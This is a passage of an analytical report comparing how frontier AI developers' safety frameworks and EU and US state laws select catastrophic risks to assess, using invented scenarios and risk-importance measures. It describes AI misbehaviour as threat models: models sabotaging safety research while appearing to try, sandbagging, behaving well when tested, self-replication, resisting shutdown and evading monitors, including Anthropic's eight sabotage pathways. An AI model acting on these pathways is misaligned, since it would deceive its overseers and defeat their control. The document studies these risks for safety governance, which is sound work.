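| The drive fails | 0.05 | 83% | 17 | 0.00005 |
| The agent mislabels the backups | 0.02 | 83% | 42 | 0.00025 |
| The employee approves unread | 0.5 | 83% | 1.8 | 0.0002 |
| Someone misuses the password | 0.0001 | 17% | 1,700 | 0.0003 |

Password misuse contributes least to today's risk, but only because the password is well protected. If that protection failed, the risk would rise about 1,700-fold.

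Neither measure directly identifies what to study next. A third measure in an NRC glossary, *uncertainty importance*, comes closer. It is the difference between *R*₁ and *R*₀ multiplied by the standard deviation of the fault's probability, which measures how uncertain that probability is. The last column is calculated from assumed standard deviations of 0.005, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.0003. Password misuse ranks first because the company knows so little about how often it happens.

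But a large uncertainty may make no difference to a decision. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, criticise importance measures for this reason and propose one that also accounts for the highest acceptable risk. Suppose the company will use the agent as long as the yearly risk stays below 2%. If it learned that employees never read the requests, the risk would rise to only 0.11% and the company would keep using the agent. If it learned that the agent always mislabels backups, the risk would be 2.5% and the company would stop using it.

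The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) described other limits in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. Parts that look minor individually can matter as a group. The thresholds for calling a part important are somewhat arbitrary, and a gap in the risk model distorts every score.

### Collisions that a careful driver would avoid

Regulators have built a form of tractability into a safety rule for automated driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, originally at up to 60 km/h. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Where the regulation gives no specific test, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

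For a car that cuts in from another lane, the regulation makes "preventable" precise. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. There must also be enough time left before impact when the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking:

time left > *v* ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first part is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. When *v* is 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

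A related standard, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), describes how to find scenarios for testing. Engineers look for conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, starting from both the traffic and the system itself, and use the tests to judge whether the car is free from unreasonable risk. It covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity, so attacks like scenarios B and C would be outside its scope.

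An AI developer would find the UN rule hard to copy. Braking distances follow from physics, and people have long experience of what careful drivers can do. There is no similar benchmark for stopping a model from corrupting safety research. The rule also works better for deciding what a manufacturer must prevent than what to study, because learning whether a scenario is preventable may take a full analysis.

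The UN has since added protection against what manufacturers fail to foresee. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's June 2026 rules for driverless vehicles also require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles on the road and to report what they find.

### Does this neglect the worst risks?

Anyone who favours scenarios that are easy to measure or fix may neglect the worst ones. In Barrett's asteroid example, astronomers had already found about 85% of the large, bright objects that pass near the Earth and knew how to look for the rest, so a funder who insisted on measurable results would have kept looking for those. Dark comets were much harder to see, and estimates of how often they hit the Earth were very uncertain. But on Barrett's assumptions, their average impact rate was about 13 times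 that of the bright objects still undiscovered.

AI developers could make the same mistake. OpenAI, for example, fully tracks a risk only if it is "measurable", although it has separate Research Categories for some other risks. Scenario D might not meet such a requirement, because a capable model could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Studying a scenario can sometimes make it testable. For example, dark comets were hard to find with ordinary telescopes, so astronomers began to search for them in infrared light. The value of such early work includes the value of the later analysis it makes possible.

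Suppose nobody can yet test for the sabotage in D, so a five-month analysis would avert only 1% of the harm instead of 30%. D's score falls from 0.06 to 0.002, and A takes its place. But the team could first spend two months trying to invent a test, with a 20% chance of success, and do the full analysis only if it succeeded:

- **Expected harm averted:** 0.2 × $0.3 billion = $0.06 billion a year
- **Expected work:** 2 + (0.2 × 5) = 3 months
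- **Harm averted per month of work:** $0.02 billion a year

That is twice E's score, so D returns to the list. Even a 4% chance of inventing a test would put D ahead of A.

This only partly answers the objection, because the 20% is another guess and supporters of any scenario could claim that a breakthrough is near. The team should therefore decide in advance what would count as progress and when to stop. A new test may also measure the wrong thing. If it catches only clumsy sabotage, a clean result could make the developer overconfident, and the analysis would do harm.

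Some scenarios will remain untestable, but analysis can still be useful if it leads to a precaution that doesn't depend on a test. In Barrett's model, the programme to divert asteroids did nothing about dark comets, while stored food helped whether or not anyone saw the comet coming. Similarly, a developer could delay a release, or have people repeat the most important safety experiments without using the model. If the team counts only technical fixes to the model when it estimates the share of harm averted, it will score D too low.

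The estimate also depends on whose decisions the team considers. A developer might release a model regardless of what an analysis of scenario E found, because most of the losses from a market crash would fall on other people. But a financial regulator could decide to limit automated trading because of the same analysis. Before spending four months on an analysis, the team should therefore write down who might act on it and what they might do differently, and check with those people.

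## Selection rules in frontier developers' safety frameworks

Developers are usually best placed to act on an analysis of their own AI models, and several frontier developers have published the rules they use to choose which severe risks to study. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes all five of the company's tests. Anthropic weighs several factors together. Meta and Google DeepMind start from severe harms and work back to the capabilities a model would need to cause them.

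These rules mostly select areas of capability, such as biology or hacking, rather than individual failure scenarios. One decision can therefore determine whether thousands of scenarios are analysed, including many that nobody has written down.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company makes an area of capability a *Tracked Category* if the area creates a risk that meets five criteria:

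- **Plausible:** analysts can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area would cause severe harm.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the comparison.
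- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This threshold is far higher than aviation's for a catastrophe, which two deaths can meet. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms in its other safety work.

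The floor applies to the whole area, not to each scenario in it. Scenario B, an attack on a power grid, would do $50 billion of damage, which is below the floor, so a developer that applied the same floor to each scenario would drop it. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity because other attacks in the area could do much more damage, and its safeguards against those should also help with B.

None of the five tests sets a minimum probability. A risk needs only a causal path to count as plausible, so a one-in-a-billion scenario could pass if someone could describe its steps. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. This order suits rare disasters because nobody can exclude one from the start by guessing that its probability is low. Scenario F, the speculative chain that ends in extinction, would still fail because nobody has described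 its steps.

Three areas met OpenAI's selection criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

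In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Because OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, it had set out almost 16 months earlier how to respond to such a finding. It has made far weaker commitments about areas that failed one of its tests for tracking.

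### Why self-improvement passed and self-replication did not

OpenAI places five other areas in what it calls *Research Categories*. They could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** behaving differently in tests from how the model behaves in real use, for example by hiding what it can do.
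- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers or sabotaging the systems that restrain the model.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone to obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon.

In these areas, OpenAI promises to develop its threat models, work on ways to measure the capabilities, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

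OpenAI used to track self-improvement and autonomous replication in a single category, "model autonomy". In April 2025 it split the category into three and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list. It explained that self-improvement presents a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, which would be hard to follow and could have severe consequences. OpenAI also has separate tests for self-improvement.

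A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It can reach the Critical threshold by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A company can check these thresholds partly from its own records of how fast it is working.

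For autonomous replication, OpenAI said only that the threat model was not yet mature enough. It did not name the criterion that replication failed to meet, though its general reason for having Research Categories suggests that the problem was measurability. The definition may also have contributed, because it covers only replication that causes severe harm without using any tracked capability. A model that hacks into servers to copy itself would therefore fall at least partly under cybersecurity. This removes one of the easiest failure scenarios to describe, and those that remain are harder to turn into a test.

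The distinction is debatable. Self-improvement does no harm by itself; the harm would come later from what the faster research produced, and OpenAI admits that those consequences are hard to predict. A model that copies itself and resists shutdown could be at least as hard to remedy. If OpenAI accepts indirect and uncertain harm in one case, the main remaining difference is that it knows how to measure self-improvement.

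Nuclear weapons show the same problem more clearly, because they can undoubtedly cause severe harm. OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so researchers can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This secrecy makes the risk harder to test but doesn't make it smaller. There are other reasons to give nuclear weapons less attention, since building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment.

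A Research Category can still affect a release. OpenAI proposes to require safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to undermine them, but only if the model reaches the High or Critical level in a Tracked Category. For sandbagging, OpenAI would either find a test that the model can't game or assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities. For autonomous replication, the only response listed is to make it a Tracked Category, so the stronger rules wouldn't apply until OpenAI did that.

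### Anthropic's weighing of factors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to state in it how it chose the risks. The policy also names the threat models that every report must include. Anthropic can therefore use its own criteria to add threat models, but it would have to amend the policy to remove any of the named ones.

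An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists what the company considers:

- **Expected damage:** a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood.
- **A clear role for AI:** AI adds to the risk that other technologies and conditions already create.
- **A check against history:** attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
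- **Help with other threats:** work on this threat would prepare the company for others.
- **Lack of early warning:** if a threat would give few signs in advance, prevention matters more.

Anthropic presents the last two as examples of additional factors, so the list is open-ended. It sets no minimum threshold for any factor and publishes no weights. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally about which threats combine high likelihood with high damage.

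Read literally, "high likelihood" would rule out scenario C, a pandemic with a yearly probability of one in 1,000. A footnote suggests a better reading. It defines expected damage in the same way as expected harm, summed over all potential harms. By that definition, C scores well, and splitting it into 2,000 variants would not change the total.

Anthropic also sets no numerical minimum for severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For new biological and chemical weapons, its policy specifies events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions. This bar seems well above OpenAI's thousands of deaths, although the two are hard to compare exactly without a figure from Anthropic.

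Anthropic's February report covers four threat models: sabotage by AI models, AI that automates research, known biological and chemical weapons, and new ones. It treats sabotage as an indirect harm. If a sabotaging model raises the chance of a later global catastrophe by half, say from 2% to 3%, Anthropic reasons that the harm is about half as large as the harm from the catastrophe itself. To rank sabotage against other threats, an analyst must also multiply by the chance that it happens. If that chance were 10%, the expected harm from sabotage would be 5% of the catastrophe's.

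Anthropic says it prioritises sabotage partly because the possible harm is close to that of its other top threats. It also considers sabotage plausible once models can do roughly what human research scientists do, because people would then let them work with very little oversight. Studying sabotage also gives the company early practice with problems it expects to meet elsewhere.

The report divides the threat into eight pathways:

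1. The model does poor work across safety research in general, while appearing to try.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides weaknesses in computer code to help later misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It runs inside the company without authorisation and stays there.
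7. It sabotages research at other large AI developers.
8. It sabotages decisions in major governments.

Scenario D, in which a model corrupts safety research on its successors, falls mainly under the second pathway. The fifth pathway is close to the autonomous replication that OpenAI left in its Research Categories. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it had concluded that replication at the levels it first considered would not need stronger safeguards. By 2026 it was again analysing a related danger, this time as a form of sabotage.

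In February, Anthropic gave more than 40 pages to the risk of sabotage, though it rated that risk "very low but not negligible". A team with a strict probability cut-off might have stopped at that rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the next report, the company then raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, a change it might have missed if it had not repeated the analysis.

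The threat model also narrowed. The February report included "more innocent mistakes" by a model in a high-stakes setting as one way that harm might occur. The August version explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He objects that an AI can do great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. If one of Anthropic's agents deleted important safety records because it mistook them for rubbish, the harm might be as great as from deliberate sabotage, but the narrower threat model would exclude it.

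### Is it better to study a few risks?

Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks will produce sturdier safeguards and better analyses than "spreading ourselves thin", and that the results often apply to other risks. Wisakanto and colleagues instead designed their hazard analysis to favour breadth over depth.

Which of them is right depends partly on how much the safeguards for different scenarios overlap. Limits on what agents may do would help with both D and scenario A, in which an agent wipes a company's records. Emergency trading halts would help with scenario E, a market crash caused by several firms' agents, but do little for the other five scenarios. A developer that studies only sabotage may therefore be fairly well prepared for A by accident but unprepared for E.

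Concentrating on a few risks can also affect how people describe other risks. As Mowshowitz paraphrases the August report's definitions, misalignment counts as "severe" only if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. He worries that such definitions encourage readers to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter. A researcher who found a dangerous behaviour outside the pathways would have no obvious way to classify it as severe.

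Anthropic also lets ease of study influence its choices, although this is not on its list of criteria. The policy's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only research on AI itself, because it expects AI systems to be strong in this field and considers it "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also argues, more convincingly, that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is stricter, but both companies study self-improvement partly because it is feasible to study.

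### Working back from the harm

In its February 2025 framework, Meta first named several catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, such as people with little skill gaining access to known biological weapons. For each outcome, it described *threat scenarios*, which set out who might cause the outcome and how, and then identified the capabilities that a model would have to supply.

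Meta's framework required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's list is similar, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. OpenAI made measurability a separate test, whereas Meta included a similar condition under "plausible" by requiring a threat scenario that analysts could simulate.

A company that starts from outcomes avoids spending months on a capability that is impressive but harmless. However, as with a fault tree, its analysis covers only scenarios that lead to the outcomes it named at the start. Meta's two areas did not cover D because they did not include sabotage by the model itself.

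Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers more ground. The company considers a wide range of risks, using its own lists, its staff's expertise and outside research. It then selects the areas in which early research suggests that severe risks are most likely to arise. There are currently four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
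- AI research by AI, together with misalignment

Within each area, analysts trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. They define a *Critical Capability Level* as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path.

This is similar to finding the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, and it has the same weakness. Suppose that every path the analysts can foresee requires a model both to design a dangerous virus and to solve problems in the laboratory. They would set the level at the two skills together. If someone could succeed with a published design and help from the model only in the laboratory, the real danger would begin at a lower level than the one they had set. (The example is invented.)

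Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to a severe scenario. That conclusion holds only for the scenarios the company has foreseen, so the original choice of areas and paths matters a great deal. OpenAI's framework gives more definite tests for making that choice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

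Version 3.1 also introduced *Tracked Capability Levels*, for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to recognise a test or hide what it was doing. Google DeepMind tests models against these levels and applies a proportionate version of its usual safeguards, whereas OpenAI uses its superficially similar Research Categories mainly for capabilities that it doesn't yet know how to test.

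### Scenarios D and E under two rules

D and E are useful for comparing OpenAI's tests with Anthropic's factors because both scenarios are severe and neither is easy to test. An assessor might apply OpenAI's tests as follows:

| OpenAI's test | D: a model corrupts safety research | E: several firms' agents crash a market |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Doubtful, because the model may behave well in tests | Doubtful, because the result depends on other firms' agents |
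| Severe | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Yes | Doubtful, because ordinary trading software can also set off a crash |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Arguable, since staff could redo the research if they found out in time | Yes, because investors lose money at once |

Neither D nor E becomes a Tracked Category. Two Research Categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging, cover much of D. No Research Category obviously covers E, because all five describe what one model can do or what someone can do with its help, while E arises from how several firms' models react to one another.

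Anthropic's factors give a different result (the damage figures are the invented ones used earlier):

| Anthropic's factor | D: a model corrupts safety research | E: several firms' agents crash a market |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $1 billion a year | $0.2 billion a year |
| A clear role for AI | Strong | Weaker, for the same reason as above |
| Check against history | Weak, because it has no precedent | Strong, because markets have often crashed |
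| Help with other threats | Strong, because bad safety research makes every other threat worse | Weak |
| Lack of early warning | Strong, because successful sabotage looks like honest work | Weaker, because smaller crashes may come first |

D is ahead on every factor except history, and Anthropic allows an exception there for specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Having a model do much of a company's safety research is a good reason to expect such a change. Anthropic's rule therefore includes D, which the company did choose in practice, and probably excludes E.

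The main disagreement is over how much the lack of a reliable test for D should count against it. OpenAI's rule keeps a risk off the tracked list if it fails any one criterion, however severe the risk is. Such rules become stricter with each added criterion. Suppose that assessors wrongly fail a deserving risk on any given criterion one time in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. The risk would then have a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of meeting all five criteria, so the company would leave out about two deserving risks in five.

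Weighing factors together lets a strong case on one make up for a weak case on another, which suits a scenario like D. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company applied its rule consistently. If Anthropic gave enough weight to history, E could rank above D, and nobody outside the company would know that the weights had changed. With OpenAI's tests, by contrast, a critic can ask which test a risk failed and dispute the answer.

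OpenAI's rule also makes it clearer what would change the result. If researchers invented a reliable test for sabotage, there would be a good case for making D a Tracked Category, and OpenAI has promised to work on such tests. Such a test would not be enough for E, because it would still be doubtful whether the risk was net new. That may be the more serious fault in the rule, since people who lose their savings in a crash are no better off because ordinary software could have caused one too.

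### The missing cyber risk

The companies' rules have produced noticeably different lists:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Core threat models | Critical levels |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Core threat model | Critical levels |
| Cyberattacks by people using AI | Tracked | Not a core threat model | Critical level |
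| Sabotage or deception by the model | Research Categories | Core threat model | Tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Not a core threat model | Same area as biological weapons |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Not a core threat model | Critical level |

All three companies cover C and AI that speeds up AI research. They disagree most visibly about cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He says he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

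Anthropic's October 2024 policy said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version. The July 2026 policy has four capability thresholds but still none for cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not explain the omission there.

Anthropic's criteria suggest possible reasons. Past cyberattacks have cost billions of dollars, but none has threatened humanity's existence or destabilised the whole world, so they seem less severe than a pandemic. The check against history also counts against them. Anthropic still has a separate team that monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks, and the sabotage pathways include a model that hides weaknesses in code.

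But the same criteria also support including cyberattacks. The check against history makes an exception for cases where AI is likely to change the pattern, and a model whose developer cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities is an obvious candidate. The factor "help with other threats" also supports including them. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the systems that monitor and confine it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. That threat deserves attention even if the attacks themselves fall short of a global catastrophe.

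Leaving cyberattacks out also limits what Anthropic can conclude in its Risk Reports. In February the company judged that risks were low "for each of our priority threat models". That judgement does not cover B, in which people use AI to help them attack a power grid. In the invented figures, B's expected harm is two and a half times that of E and half that of D. A reader who wants to know the total risk from Anthropic's models would need another source for B.

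### How the frameworks score

In a study published in December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The criteria for identifying risks matter most for selection. For these, the reviewers considered whether a company covers the risks already known to researchers, justifies any it excludes, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. Almost no companies searched systematically for unknown risks, which fits what Mylius found about how developers draw up their lists.

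SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice from any framework on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 50% and 10% on two equally important criteria, and another scores 20% and 40%. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 45%. For the twelve real frameworks, this score was 52%.

Even the highest-scoring company, at 35%, could therefore improve a great deal by copying what other companies already do. The rest of the gap is harder to close, because no company had a good enough example.

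These scores are for published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also depend on SaferAI's view of good risk management, which comes from industries with a longer record of accidents. Since the study, Anthropic has published its selection criteria, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework.

To justify excluding a risk, a company needs to publish not only its criteria but also which risks it considered and why each excluded one failed. OpenAI comes closest, because its framework briefly explains why it stopped tracking nuclear weapons, autonomous replication and persuasion. But the explanation for replication does not identify which criterion it failed, so an outside researcher who wanted it tracked again would have to guess what evidence OpenAI would need.

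## Risks that the law requires developers to assess

When OpenAI revised its list of tracked risks in April 2025, it could choose which risks to leave out. The European Union and three American states have since adopted rules that limit that choice. The EU's rules name four risks and describe a procedure for finding others. The states define catastrophic risk, and developers work out which scenarios fit the definition.

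### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, which is roughly the risk that a model's advanced capabilities cause large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other appropriate methods. The Commission has been able to enforce the law itself since 2 August 2026.

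Every company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
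- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A company must analyse each of these risks before concluding that it is low for its model. It can't exclude a risk because it is hard to measure, although OpenAI's five tests would allow that.

### How companies must look for other risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires companies to search for systemic risks that are not among the four. The search has three steps:

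1. **Compile a list of possible risks.** The list has to draw on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must take account of outside research, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
2. **Analyse each risk,** including its nature and what might cause it.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.**

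Appendix 1 gives the factors for the second step. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread widely through the products and companies that use the model. Six other characteristics strengthen the case:

- The risk grows as models become more capable.
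- It grows as more people use them.
- The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Unlike OpenAI's tests, the Code allows a harm that is both slow and reversible to qualify.

The appendix also lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, ten tendencies and 13 features of a model or its surroundings. Analysts can use these much as chemical engineers use guide words, asking how each one could contribute to harm. The tendencies include colluding or conflicting with other AI systems, and the examples of risks include risks to economic security. An analyst who worked through both lists should therefore think of scenario E, in which several firms' AI agents crash a market.

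E might still be excluded at the third step. As with OpenAI's "net new" test, a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, because ordinary trading software can also cause a crash.

The Code sets no probability cut-off for this search. In doubtful cases, companies should consider both the probability and the severity of harm when interpreting the appendix. They should also take precautions where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and consider where current trends in research and adoption may lead. A company that followed this advice could not drop a scenario merely because it had never happened.

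Measure 2.2 then requires companies to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. The measure is a single sentence, and it lets each company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. One company might write 50 scenarios for biological weapons while another writes two.

The scenarios matter again when a company wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. This gives companies an incentive to search less thoroughly for new scenarios, because doing so makes the condition easier to meet.

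### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025 as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two harms in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
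- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

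The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

California's minimum severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An earlier draft of the law set a higher threshold of more than 100 casualties, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

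The words "foreseeable and material" are the closest thing in the definition to a probability cut-off, but SB 53 defines neither word and gives no number. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the original version of New York's bill had a stricter test, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that test would exclude almost every low-probability scenario, including an AI-assisted pandemic with a one in 1,000 chance per year. Under SB 53's wording, such a pandemic is foreseeable, and its size is a good reason to call the risk material.

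The six invented scenarios show how differently the two sets of rules work:

| | Must a signatory of the EU Code assess it? | Does it fit California's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A: an agent wipes a company's records | Probably not, because the effects are too limited | No, because the damage is only $0.1 billion |
| B: attackers use AI to help them strike a power grid | Yes, under cyber offence | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control |
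| C: someone uses AI to help cause a pandemic | Yes, under biological risks | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon |
| D: a model corrupts safety research | Yes, under loss of control | Doubtful, because the harm may come later and in several incidents |
| E: several firms' agents crash a market | Only if the company identifies it as systemic | Probably not, because none of the three kinds of conduct clearly fits |
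| F: a speculative chain ends in extinction | Depends on the steps | Depends on the steps |

Scenario B would do $50 billion of damage, 50 times California's floor. California's definition still excludes it if human attackers direct the model throughout, though it would cover the same attack by a model acting alone. A developer that studied only the scenarios the definition covers could therefore miss one of the most obvious ways for criminals to misuse its model.

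Even for risks inside the definition, developers keep a good deal of discretion, because SB 53 does not specify the capability thresholds or the scenarios to assess. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and reduce them. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new model.

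### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original bill covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50 people.

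New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also does not count a fall in the value of equity as damage to property, so investors' share losses in scenario E would not count towards the $1 billion. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

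Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act's main addition is a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

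Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two and argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard. This makes compliance simpler for developers, but the three laws also share most of their gaps. None of them clearly covers B when human attackers stay in charge.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

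The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. A model would reach the "Critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, without making it a Research Category.

OpenAI's two main arguments were that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead set rules for its models' behaviour, restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would therefore no longer assess the risk of persuasion before releasing a model.

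OpenAI did not name the criterion that persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found only one plausible candidate, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that this requirement makes sense for problems that people can fix as they arise. But a persuasive model could convince people that nothing needs fixing, so a harm that is reversible in theory might never be reversed. This is a strong objection to excluding very persuasive models, though it is weaker for ordinary propaganda, which other people can notice and answer.

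Other critics were more suspicious of the company's motives. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change looked like a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI just wanted more revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

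An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack and hard to test before release. He had a point about testing. A laboratory can measure whether a model changes someone's mind in one conversation, but the success of an influence campaign also depends on who runs it, how many people it reaches and what they hear from others.

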